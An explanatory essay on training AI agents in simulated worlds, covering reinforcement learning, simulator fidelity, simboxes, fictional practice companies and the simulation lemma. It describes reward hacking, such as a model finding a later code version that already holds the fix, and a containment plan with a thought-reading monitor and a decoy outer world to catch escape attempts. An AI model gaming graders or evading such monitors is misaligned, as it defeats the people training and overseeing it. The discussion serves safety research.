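# Training AI in simulated worlds, and how accurate the simulation must be

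## How an AI is trained and scored in a simulated world

An AI system trained in simulation learns by trial and error in an artificial environment. The system acts, the environment responds, a program scores the outcome, and the training procedure alters the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have long trained robots and game-playing programs this way. AI companies now do the same with language models that write software, fill in spreadsheets and click through websites.

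Simulators matter because the underlying method, reinforcement learning, needs a great many attempts. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of artificial training worlds, lists several problems with training in the real world: trials are slow and expensive, nobody can undo a collision or a message sent in error, feedback comes only after the agent has acted, and physical robots and live websites are hard to copy in bulk. A simulator eases all of these problems but introduces inaccuracies of its own. What an agent learns from simulated customers, for example, applies to real customers only where they behave the same way.

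### One shop, many times over

Suppose a shop sells one product, kettles, which it buys for $20 each. An AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions and receives observations in return) sets the price every morning. On Monday it observes 40 kettles in stock, six sales the day before and a delivery due in ten days. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions and usually a neural network, turns these numbers into a probability for each possible price: 20% for $28, 50% for $30 and 30% for $32. The agent picks a price at random using these probabilities and gets $32. The simulator, a program that imitates the shop's customers, calculates how many people walk in and how many of them buy at that price. The result is five sales, which leaves 35 kettles. The reward, which is the number that training tries to increase, is the day's profit, 5 × ($32 − $20) = $60. The process then repeats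 for Tuesday.

The run, called a rollout, stops after 30 simulated days. So far the policy has not changed. The training program resets the shop to the same Monday and runs the month again, perhaps 64 times. Prices and customers involve chance, so the totals differ. One month might earn $1,500 and another $1,900. The program compares each total with the group's average and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) so that the choices made in the better months become slightly more probable and those made in the worse months slightly less. The altered policy then plays the next batch. After thousands of rounds, it may well charge more when the shelf is nearly empty and the delivery is still a week away, even though no programmer wrote that rule.

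Language models go through the same loop, except that the action is a piece of text, a command or a click. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual package as an environment, a task and a grader. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, for instance, the task may be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference answer. If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, comparing their scores doesn't show which approach works better, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

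Such a set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five components, which in the shop are as follows.

- The state, s, is everything about the shop that bears on what happens next: stock, weekday, delivery date, and also how many people nearby want a kettle and what they would pay.
- The action, a, is the price.
- The transition, P(s′ | s, a), is the probability of each possible next state s′, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters.
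- The reward, R, is the day's profit.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The agent seldom sees the whole state. It sees yesterday's sales and has to infer what people are willing to pay.

The value of a policy π is the average discounted total reward it earns, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward on day t and E is the average over all random outcomes. A profit of $100 ten days away counts for about $35 today if γ = 0.9 and about $90 if γ = 0.99. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets 1 − γ as a fixed chance at every step that the process ends, with no further reward. A shop with γ = 0.99 then lasts 100 days on average. This number, 1/(1 − γ), is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count.

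Every policy therefore has two values, one in the simulator and one in the real shop, and training raises only the simulated one. The difference between them is the sim-to-real gap. Suppose the simulated neighbours still buy at $45 and the real ones do not. The policy will learn to charge $45. This is model exploitation, in which a policy scores highly because the simulated world behaves wrongly. Reward hacking, by contrast, can happen even in a perfect copy of the street. If the owner wants profit but the reward counts revenue, the policy will sell kettles below cost. The agent cannot fix this because the system's designer has to specify the reward, as an older text also entitled *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out.

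### Where the simulated world comes from

A programmer can write the rules of a simulated world by hand. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a large example, in which an AI agent is tested by running a fictional software firm for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Explicit rules decide nearly everything. The simulator contains 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a hidden minimum quality they will accept at each price and subscribes if the product meets it. An equation calculates the day's cash by adding subscription and advertising income and subtracting the costs of computing, operations and development. The designers chose rules over a language model because in Vending-Bench, an earlier simulated business, a supplier played by a language model could reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Such promises have no effect on fixed rules, but each rule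 is somebody's guess about how customers behave, and the agent will learn any errors in that guess.

Building replicas by hand is expensive. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that a replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good replica of a complex product, such as the office messaging program Slack, costs around $300,000, and several estimated that individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each.

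A world model replaces the programmer's rules with rules learned from data. The builder fits a neural network to records of the shop's state, the price it charged and what happened next, without needing to know why customers buy. But the records cover only what the shop did, so if the owner always charged between $28 and $32, the model's forecast for $45 is extrapolation. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this the action-coverage gap. The records can also be confounded. If the owner raised prices before every holiday, high prices go with high sales in the data, and the network may forecast that kettles sell better at higher prices. Trying different prices in otherwise identical situations fixes this, but such data is expensive to collect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied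 Decision-Making?*, make the same point about robots, for which video is plentiful but records of several actions tried from one starting point are scarce.

The easiest simulated world to set up is one that a language model improvises. The builder describes the shop in a prompt, and the model writes the replies of the till, the supplier or the customer. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on such replies, with no working software behind them. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a free model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, as the simulator. Training an agent of the same size took 30 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, four for the agent and four for the simulator. A rival method, in which larger commercial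 models first write the environments as program code, took 170 hours on the same machine. However, a language model has no stock record unless someone gives it one, so its replies can be wrong about how many kettles are left.

The agent's attempts use computing time, whatever simulates the world. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that an agent makes 64 attempts at each task in one training run, using 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 per task, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in concluding that cheap ones are a false economy, though its multiplication is right.

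### Accurate enough for what?

Tang and colleagues do not claim that their simulator matches reality. They argue that an agent learning to call a weather service has to pick the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the answer correctly, so it hardly matters whether the simulated service reports the true weather in Seattle. This argument seems sound for that use, but it fails for the kettle shop, where the agent has to learn how sales respond to price. An agent that only handles refunds could practise in the same shop even if customers bought at random.

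Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches reality in the respects that matter for a stated use. Oefinger and colleagues take this principle from safety engineering, where assessors certify that a simulator is sufficient for a declared purpose, not that it is realistic in general. Yu and colleagues argue from theory that fidelity is well defined only relative to a set of policies and the outcomes one cares about. They sort the evidence that builders offer into eight levels, but four properties are enough for the shop: a simulator may look right, predict the next step well, predict long runs well, or rank policies in the order of their real results. Anyone choosing a policy needs the ranking to be right, but builders often offer evidence of something else.

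How realistic a simulated world looks is the weakest evidence of its accuracy. Oefinger and colleagues compared two world models that generate driving video, and the one with the better pictures followed the driver's actions less well. Text simulations can also look right while being wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the exact state of a software tool, the tool's code and a command, and asked for the reply and the new state. On commands that should change the state, GLM-5, a Chinese model, got the reply exactly right 82% of the time but the new state only 21% of the time. No model got the state right in more than 23% of these cases. The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may understate what such models can do. Errors like these are a problem for training because the agent can't notice them. For example, a simulated till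 could print a correct receipt while the stock count behind it is wrong.

Next-step accuracy is better evidence, but still not enough. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used a standard exercise in which a controller plans with a learned model to balance a pole on a moving cart. They took a model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer to make the controller worse, while penalizing any loss of predictive accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the model's next-step predictions slightly improved. Because they lowered the reward deliberately, this result doesn't show how often such a mismatch occurs in practice. They also trained 1,000 models of the cart without this interference and found no clear relation between reward and accuracy measured over the full range of situations.

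Small errors also compound over time. If a simulator overstates the growth of the shop's clientele by 1% a day, after 100 days it will have 2.7 times as many customers as the real shop. Yu and colleagues report that many world models do well when they continue a real recording but degrade sharply when they have to continue from their own predictions. Even a model that passes this harder test may do so only on familiar behaviour. For example, a model that reproduces last year's daily sales at last year's prices may still be wrong about sales at other prices, which it must predict to evaluate a new pricing policy.

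A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its forecasts are wrong. If it overstates sales by 20% at every price, all its sales predictions are wrong, but it still ranks any two fixed prices correctly as long as stock does not run out. Researchers can test ranking directly by running several policies in both the simulator and the real world and comparing the two orders. Yu and colleagues examined roughly forty works on robot world models for this kind of use, and only about a dozen made this comparison. *WorldArena*, a 2026 benchmark that measures both video quality and usefulness for robots, is one of the few sources that show how the two can differ. According to Yu and colleagues, it ranks world models differently on each measure.

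Even a good ranking covers only the policies tested, and training searches for new ones. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mismatched No More* that training may lead an agent to the small fraction of situations where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. This is model exploitation again, and it follows from the mathematics of optimising against an imperfect model. In their survey, Yu and colleagues found essentially no work that measured model exploitation.

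### The jobs that people still do

Someone has to build the world, set the tasks, judge the results and check the outcome in reality. Claims of training "without human involvement" usually apply to only some of these jobs. In CEO-Bench, people wrote the world and the scoring rule, and the program then runs by itself. Li and colleagues did without most of the world-building.

Tang and colleagues went further than either, using an 8-billion-parameter model to invent the tasks, play the user and the tools, and act as the verifier, the program or model that decides whether the agent did the task and so sets the reward. People still supplied a list of tools with names and parameters, wrote the prompts, and set five criteria for good performance, including meeting the user's intent and efficiency. A rule-based scorer marked 20 of the agent's attempts as wrong, but the researchers read them and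 found that half were right. Finally, they tested the agent, without real customers, on two public benchmarks, one of which is a set of simulated airline, retail and telephone-company cases.

People do a larger share of the work in the commercial trade. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the bottleneck is managing experts and controlling quality as the number of tasks grows, since experts are not especially hard to find. Their main worry was reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. It takes many rounds of revision to make a grader that such tricks can't fool.

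Unlike the other jobs, checking the outcome in reality still requires a trial on real people, even when a machine does the work. A till can record sales automatically, but the shop learns that $45 was too much only by charging real people $45. A firm that drops this check along with its staff no longer gets feedback from the real world.

### Two meanings of self-improvement

An agent that learns from its own rollouts improves itself in the sense that it produces the experience it learns from. Training changes the agent's weights, but the learning procedure, the reward and the simulator stay as people made them, so the agent will not learn to design a better agent however long it runs.

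"Self-improvement" also has an older, broader meaning. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of machines able to design more capable successors, and of an "intelligence explosion" that might follow. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in both senses. Its history of the field reserves "true" self-improvement for systems that rewrite their own methods, so it classes Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which improved by playing, as only a learning system. But its catalogue of current methods includes language models that update their weights after practice in simulated environments. The narrower term "recursive self-improvement" is also used inconsistently. Researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, stopped using it as a technical term after finding that some writers apply it whenever a model's abilities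 help to make better models, while others require progress to be fully autonomous or faster than exponential.

In simulated worlds, self-improvement means training a policy on its own experience. This training can also contribute to self-improvement in the broader sense, where AI helps build better AI. The environments that Barber and Denain describe include AI research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. An agent that practises on these tasks is still an ordinary learner, but what it learns could help people or other agents build its successor.

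## Proposals for training without people, and the arguments for and against them

An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulated world doesn't need people to show it what to do. Some people want to use this kind of training to find out whether an AI is safe before it interacts with real people, or to keep a powerful AI from learning about us at all. For these purposes, the best simulated world is one unlike ours. Others want an AI that can do office work or run a company, so they need a world that closely resembles ours.

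### Simboxes

Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposed raising AI agents in closed virtual worlds, which he called simboxes (short for "simulation sandboxes"), to learn which designs make the agents kind as well as clever. He expected researchers to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person at most things, probably within the decade and by imitating the brain. Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and he thought it reckless to test AGI, which he considered more dangerous, anywhere else.

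A simbox tests a design, meaning the structure of an agent's network and its learning rules. Researchers would train agents of each design from scratch, see how capable they become, score them for altruism, and drop or revise the designs that do badly. They would repeat this in larger and more complicated worlds, then train only the best design on real-world knowledge.

In the design that Cannell favours, a young agent starts out selfish and seeks "empowerment", which is control over its own future. One formal measure of empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's actions and its later observations, or how much one can learn about the observations from the actions. Living among other agents, it learns to predict what they want. A mechanism modelled on the brain then connects these predictions to the agent's own goals, so that by adulthood it works to empower others. The agent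 may never learn enough if it turns altruistic too early, and may already be powerful and selfish if it turns too late.

The simulated world must contain other agents with their own wishes and with reasons both to cooperate and to compete. The simplest version is a text adventure in which a language model reads the agents' typed commands and writes what each of them sees. Later versions would look like Minecraft, a video game about building and survival, and eventually like reality, but with magic instead of technology. Magic gives clever agents a hard puzzle. It also lets researchers see what an agent does with the equivalent of a nuclear weapon without teaching it any engineering.

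The agents would know nothing of our world and would lack even the concepts of a computer or a simulation. Cannell would also design worlds whose religions don't judge altruism, because an agent that expects kindness to be rewarded in the afterlife has a selfish reason to be kind, and its testers could not tell whether it was truly altruistic.

He defines alignment as the degree to which an agent steers the world where others would steer it if they could. The underlying mathematics is roughly a dot product. Each outcome gets one number for how much the agent wants it and another for how much its neighbour does, and the alignment score is the sum of the products of these pairs. The sum is positive if the two mostly want the same things and negative if they want opposite things. Researchers would put an agent in situations where its choice matters a great deal to others, and panels of human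 judges, who can also read the agent's thoughts, would rate what it does. Small AI models would learn to predict the ratings so that researchers could score many more cases.

In the last test, one agent wins enough magical power to decide the fate of its world. It can give up its own life to revive and empower all the others, or it can rule forever to their detriment. The researchers could then copy the other agents, living and dead, out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in.

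The ratings never enter the simulated world, so an agent can't learn to impress its judges. But researchers would still use the ratings to choose between designs, and a design whose agents only look altruistic could also pass this test.

Cannell thinks that the exact physics of a simbox hardly matter, because intelligent agents learn the physics of whatever world they grow up in. But the ranking of designs has to be right. If one design produces kinder agents than another in a fantasy village, it must also do so when researchers train both on real-world data. His own theory makes this doubtful, since he also argues that a mind depends mostly on the world that formed it. To address this, he proposes scoring designs in many worlds of increasing complexity and using the trend to predict how they will behave outside, but he offers no experimental results.

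### Two objections to simboxes

A critic who discussed the essay with Cannell online agreed with much of it, and said that if AI improves gradually, success will probably involve many rounds of simulated testing. But the critic doubted that simboxes would be affordable or could test the most dangerous case.

Language models learn quickly because they can train on what people have already written on the internet. An agent in a simbox can't be allowed to read it, because it would learn about computers, machine learning and probably its own situation. The critic therefore thought that producing replacement training material would be more like simulating a civilisation than training one agent, because the simulator would have to run a population of agents for long enough to create a culture worth learning from.

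Cannell replied that an agent needs only about 20 years of experience. A hundred copies that run in parallel and pool what they learn could gather this in about ten weeks. Writers could supply the history and the books, as they already do for fantasy games, and would only have to leave out modern knowledge. He cited the precedent of VPT, a program that reached expert level at Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of human play. But VPT learned largely from videos of people playing, and the critic had said a simbox would lack such ready-made human material.

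They also disagreed about the number of training runs. Cannell reasoned that if it takes N runs to find a good design, doing them all in simboxes adds only one more, a final run on real-world knowledge. He estimated that this run needs 10²⁵ operations (10¹⁶ a second for 30 years), which would cost less than $10 million on the hardware of the time. The calculation assumes that developers would otherwise have done the same N runs in some other simulated world. Cannell told the critic to forget language models and think of the AI laboratory DeepMind, whose agents had progressed from Atari games towards Minecraft. But the leading systems of 2026 are language models trained on human text, so their developers would have to start the search again if they switched to simboxes.

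The critic's other objection is that a simbox can't show what happens when an AI makes itself more intelligent by discovering an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Suppose an agent in a fantasy world brews a potion that doubles its intelligence. To simulate the effect, the researchers have to actually make the agent smarter. They could give it more computing power, but the first agents of this kind would probably already use about as much as anyone can supply. They could give it a better learning algorithm, but if they knew of one, they would have used it from the start.

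Cannell first replied that brains are already close to the limit of efficiency, so an AI that matches them will have little left to discover. If he is wrong, he said, researchers can add each new algorithm to the next simbox, or give it to the agents as a potion halfway through a run. Agents that had proved safe could also "graduate" and help design their successors in the real world. The critic thought the evidence on brains was too weak to rely on. If large improvements are still possible, the critic wanted researchers to look for goals they can prove safe at any level of intelligence, and for ways to stop an AI from improving itself rapidly.

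The critic seems right that the gap remains. Researchers can test an agent with a new algorithm only after someone has found the algorithm. If an agent finds one after leaving the simbox, researchers will not have tested what the agent does with it.

### An invented world for frontier models

Cannell's agents start with no knowledge, whereas language models learn from nearly everything people have written, including descriptions of AI laboratories, safety tests and off switches. Under a proposal posted on an AI-safety forum in 2026, developers would use current models to write a complete imaginary world, "nothing like ours", and train the next frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) on that text instead of human writing.

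The purpose of this proposal is containment. The proposer doubts that anyone can make such a model trustworthy and wants it to lack accurate knowledge of people and of possible escape routes. This should make it worse at manipulating people and at finding a way out.

The invented world can contain mistakes, as long as they don't give clues about the real one. If developers removed relativity from real physics, a clever model would notice the inconsistencies and work out what was missing. The proposer argues that inconsistencies in a wholly imaginary world wouldn't help a model learn about reality. Each generation of models would also find and repair inconsistencies before developers trained the next generation.

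A second model would read the first one's thoughts and stop the run if the first began to suspect that its world was a simulation. Developers wouldn't delete the idea of a simulation from the first model, because without it the model might reason towards escape in terms that the monitor can't recognise. They would also build a decoy, a fake outer world that is easier to break into than the real one, and any attempt to break into it would set off the alarm.

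The proposer admits that the plan could fail in at least two ways. A capable model might reconstruct our world from the statistical traces of human writing in text written by today's models. A thief who stole the trained model could also tell it about our world and run it without the monitor. The proposer doesn't address a gap in the argument that the models writing the invented world can't slant it towards any real-world aim because they know nothing of the real world. Only later generations of these models would lack that knowledge, because the first writers are today's models, which know our world well.

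One commenter objected that the plan means giving up almost every current use of AI. The proposer would give the model only the few real facts each job requires, perhaps using a weaker AI to select them. This could work for a self-contained math puzzle. But a model that sets the price of kettles needs to know about incomes, habits, holidays and rival shops, and it learns more from each of these facts about the world the plan is meant to hide.

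### Learning from consequences

A practice office used to train an agent for work must be realistic, because the agent may learn any errors in it. This is the opposite of the requirement for the invented world, where realistic details would leak information about the real one.

The main argument for such training is that a model cannot learn enough by copying people. A model that imitates the kettle shop's owner learns which prices the owner charged, but not what would have happened at other prices. An agent can find that out only by acting and observing the response. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay that AI will increasingly learn from its own interaction with the world instead of from human data. They called the coming period the "era of experience".

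The argument is convincing about the limits of imitation, but it leaves open where the responses should come from. This omission matters a great deal when the consequences depend on what people decide to do, but hardly at all when a computer can check them exactly, such as whether a program runs or crashes.

An online exchange about automated chief executives centered on this problem. One participant imagined a record of everything a successful founder thought, wrote and did over several years. Training could reward the decisions that led to a funding round, a rise in sales or a good hire. The participant conceded that this would not be enough data on its own, which is surely right, since a founder closes only a handful of funding rounds.

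The other participant doubted that such records could produce an AI able to invent a business and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. No one could collect the records anyway, since founders can't write down all their thoughts. But Jeff Bezos founded Amazon without studying any such records, so another method must exist, and programmers will keep trying until they find it.

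The first participant answered that trial and error would then need an accurate simulation of a startup, including its employees, customers, competitors and outside events, and that this sounded just as impractical. More likely, developers will first build an assistant for human chief executives and use it to collect data, or they will build an AI so capable that what it learns on easier tasks is enough to run a company.

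The example of Bezos shows that a mind can learn to run a company without a founder's diary, but not that it can do so without a real market, because he had real customers from the start. Chen and colleagues' simulated software firm provides a market of a kind, in which an agent can fail any number of times, but its customers follow rules that the designers guessed. The assistant avoids this guesswork by learning from a real company, and a person remains in charge while it learns.

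### Fictional companies

Nobody has published a simulator that meets the first participant's requirements, but companies now sell practice worlds for narrower office jobs. One simulates Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer invented by the AI-training company Turing. According to the radio station WOWO's summary of a report in The Atlantic, it contains financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and office gossip. The imaginary employees have salaries and private lives. They also burn out and rarely take time off, which raises the question of whether an AI could pick up bad working habits from them.

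Professionals write much of this material. AI companies hire former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants to recreate the kind of work they used to do. WOWO mentions a lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility, for which the writers produced more than 100 documents, including medical insurance records, letters and a death certificate.

On its sales page *Structure the next generation of model reasoning*, Turing describes each of its environments as a self-contained program with the usual tasks, resets and verifier.

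Plato, a San Francisco startup founded in 2025, copies the software and tasks of jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that the company pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. Plato scores both the final result and how the agent worked, including whether it followed the rules, and says this stops agents from gaming the test. Such checks should catch some reward hacking but can't catch all of it, because an agent can also learn to satisfy them.

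Other companies prefer real records to invented ones. Futurism's *Whale Fall*, citing Forbes, reports that the founders of failed startups now sell their employees' old emails and messages to firms that turn them into practice worlds. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock holding company of this sort, says that AI developers need the "noise" of real workplaces to test their models accurately. He has an interest in saying so, and Stanciuc reports that micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data. Still, the claim is plausible, because an invented archive contains only the confusion its writers thought of, while a real one contains duplicate files, unanswered questions and people who contradict each other.

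An agent that looks for a mistake in Cirrus Sleep's accounts only needs documents that agree with one another except at the mistake. An agent that sets the price of the company's pillows needs realistic buyers. Even an authentic archive of emails cannot supply these, because a defunct startup's messages record only how customers reacted to what that startup did.

### Who will write the tasks

Nearly all of these worlds depend on human authors. In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (2025), Brendan Foody, chief executive of the recruitment company Mercor, expects this to continue. He compares filing a tax return, which people pay for every year, with teaching an AI to file tax returns, which they pay for only once. He therefore expects human work to shift from doing tasks to designing environments and standards for AI, and believes this will last as long as people can do anything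 that agents can't.

His evidence is a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes that a leading AI agent made when using a certain tool, and wrote scoring guides for those mistakes. At first everyone could find some, but six months later only 20 people could. The organisers then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person more than ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again.

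Mercor sells this kind of work, so Foody has a financial interest in his argument. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year to grade AI systems on small tasks such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief. Foody's interest doesn't make him wrong, but his example also supports the sceptics he is answering. Four-fifths of the team lost their advantage within six months, and only much longer tasks restored it, though he doesn't say how long the restored advantage lasted.

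His tax example raises another difficulty, because if people need to teach each task only once, their employment depends on a steady supply of new tasks that agents still fail. People may not even have to write those tasks, since Tang and colleagues' small model generated its own practice tasks. But people still set the standards for good work, and in law or medicine those standards are the difficult part. For example, a language model can write another hundred documents about a death in a care home, but someone still has to know which legal argument should win.

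## What mathematics says about training on an inaccurate simulator

No simulated company is exactly right, so anyone who trains an agent in one needs to know how much error is tolerable. Mathematically, the tolerable error depends heavily on how far ahead the agent has to plan. A simulator can be accurate enough for a week of decisions but badly misleading over a year, because each day's small error changes the situation the next day starts from.

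### How small errors add up

Kearns and Singh introduced the basic result, now called the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real world. They needed it because their agent learns a model of an unknown world as it acts, and they had to show that a policy planned with a nearly correct model does nearly as well in reality.

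Suppose the same pricing policy runs in the real kettle shop and in its simulator, starting from the same Monday. P(s′ | s, a) is the real probability of each next state, and P̂(s′ | s, a) is the simulated one. The lemma measures the gap between them by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P − P̂| over all next states. If the real shop is equally likely to sell five or six kettles, but the simulator gives five sales a 60% chance and six sales 40%, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the simulator puts 10% of the probability on the wrong outcome. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

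By Tuesday morning, the probabilities for the two shops overlap by at least 1 − δ. Each further day preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the remaining overlap, so after t days it is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. The rest of the probability belongs to runs that have drifted apart, and for these the lemma assumes the worst, that one shop earns the maximum and the other earns nothing. If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected difference on day t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

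|V − V̂| ≤ Σ γᵗ[1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = δh(h − 1) / (1 + (h − 1)δ),

where V and V̂ are the policy's real and simulated values and h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024) proved this version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Their formula also allows for errors in the reward and measures transition errors on a scale twice as large, but with correct rewards it reduces to the one above. The older bound was δh(h − 1), the numerator of the newer one. It counts a new error every day, even in runs that have already gone wrong, so the errors can add up to more than 100% of the probability. With δ = 0.01 and h = 500, no policy can earn more than 500 units, but the older bound allows a difference of 2,495, while the newer one allows 417.

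No one can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In the shop version of their case, the real customers stay forever, and the shop earns 1 unit a day. The simulated customers have a 1% chance each day of leaving for good, after which the shop earns nothing. With an effective horizon of 100 days, the real shop is worth 100 units and the simulated one about 50. If the error runs the other way, so that the real customers may leave but the simulated ones never do, the simulator makes a bad policy look about twice as valuable as it is.

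The same error does much less harm over a shorter period. Lobel and Parr's method gives a maximum difference of 4 units out of 30 (13%) for a 30-day month without discounting, and 268 out of 365 (73%) for a year.

Reward errors accumulate more slowly than transition errors. If the simulator predicts sales correctly but misstates each day's reward by up to 0.01, a policy's value over an effective horizon of 100 days is off by at most 1 unit, compared with 50 for a transition error of 0.01. This comparison applies only to small reward errors. A reward that counts revenue instead of profit can be wrong by a large amount every day.

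The bound so far applies to a single policy in two worlds. Lobel and Parr show that for a policy trained to be the best in the simulator, the loss can be twice that bound, because the simulator may overrate the policy that training selects and underrate the policy that is actually best. At δ = 0.01 and h = 100, the loss can therefore be as much as 99.5 units out of 100, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. At δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 2 units.

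### Which errors count

The lemma can also be written as an exact equation, which is more informative than the bound. Jamieson gives it in lecture notes for a University of Washington course:

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹(P − P̂)V^π.

Here Q is the value of taking an action now and following policy π afterwards. The inverted matrix gives how often the policy visits each situation in the simulator, with later visits discounted. (P − P̂)V^π is the difference between the expected future value of the next state in reality and in the simulator. The total error is the product of these two parts, summed over all situations.

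So an error matters only if the policy leads to situations the simulator gets wrong and the error changes how much the shop can expect to earn. A simulator may predict sales at $45 very badly, but this doesn't affect the value of a policy that never charges $45. Getting the colour of customers' coats wrong doesn't matter either, as long as coat colour is unrelated to kettle sales.

Training complicates this because it changes which parts of the simulator the policy uses. An error in what the simulator predicts at a price of $45 may be harmless at the start, but it can matter a great deal once the policy has learned to charge that price.

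### Reversed rankings

A simulator can misjudge the value of every policy and still be useful for choosing between policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, therefore defines model exploitation by how policies rank. Two versions of a world with the same reward, such as reality and a simulator, are exploitable for a given set of policies if some policy A in the set earns more than another policy B in one version but less than B in the other. This definition applies even if training would never find such a pair.

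Reversals are provably unavoidable, with two exceptions, when the set of policies contains an open subset. An open subset is a region in which one can change every action probability slightly, in any direction, and still have a policy in the set. The exceptions are when both worlds rank all the policies in the same order and when one of the worlds gives every policy the same value.

To see why, suppose the shop's policy has two dials, which set the chance of charging $32 when the shelf is full and when it is nearly empty. In reality, turning up the first dial by one percentage point adds $3 to monthly profit, and turning up the second by the same amount adds $1. In the simulator, the effects are $1 and $3. Turning up either dial therefore raises profit both in reality and in the simulator. But if the first goes up one point and the second goes down two, real profit rises by $1 while simulated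 profit falls by $5, so the old and new settings are a reversed pair.

Ruling out every such combination would require the dials to have the same relative effects in both worlds at every setting. The proof makes the same argument with gradients, the directions in which each world's value rises fastest. Wherever the gradients point in different directions, some small change helps in one world and hurts in the other. If they point the same way throughout a small region, the ranking of all policies must be the same in both worlds. This follows because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and such a function is determined everywhere by its values in a small region.

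The theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best, so discarding bad policies doesn't remove the reversals. It does limit how much profit a reversal can lose. If every policy in the set earns within $10 of the best real profit, choosing the wrong one loses at most $10.

### Small sets of policies, and the link with reward hacking

Exploitation closely resembles reward hacking. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, except that the two versions differ in their rewards rather than in how the world behaves. They too found that reversals are unavoidable on rich policy sets. For a finite set, however, they proved that an imperfect but safe substitute for the reward nearly always exists. It ranks the policies somewhat differently from the true reward, for example by treating two as equal, but never reverses a pair.

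*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a counterexample to the corresponding claim about simulators. The counterexample has two situations, each with one rewarded action, and three policies. The first policy takes the rewarded action in both situations, the second in only one, and the third in neither. The first policy ranks highest and the third lowest no matter how one situation leads to the other. Every possible simulator therefore gives the same ranking, so none ranks the policies differently but safely.

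The researchers conclude that exploitation persists even in finite policy sets, but this example doesn't show that, because it contains no reversal. It shows only that a safe and different simulator doesn't always exist, which is not evidence of how dangerous small sets are.

If the simulation lemma limits the error in every policy's value to B, the simulator correctly ranks any two policies whose real values differ by more than 2B. A shop that compares five fixed price plans with clearly different profits can therefore avoid ranking them in the wrong order by using a sufficiently accurate simulator. This guarantee may not help a training program that adjusts thousands of probabilities by tiny amounts, because the policies it compares may differ too little in value.

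For any reversal caused by a wrong simulator, some wrong reward produces the same reversal in the correct world, but the converse is false. Suppose the shop's owner rewards the agent for each $45 price label it prints, regardless of sales. The agent then ranks policies only by the labels they print. Errors in the simulated customers could not cause this mistake, and making the customers more accurate could not correct it.

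### A safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the definition also has a version with a tolerance, ε. Two worlds are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one world favours the first by more than ε and the other favours the second by more than ε. The two margins then add up to more than 2ε. But the simulation lemma limits the difference between the worlds to at most B on each policy, so the margins can't add up to more than 2B. The worlds therefore can't be ε-exploitable if B ≤ ε.

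Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which this guarantee holds:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the tolerance is 1 unit, which is the most the shop can earn in a day, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 days, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101 days. Planning ten times as far ahead requires reducing the error roughly a hundredfold.

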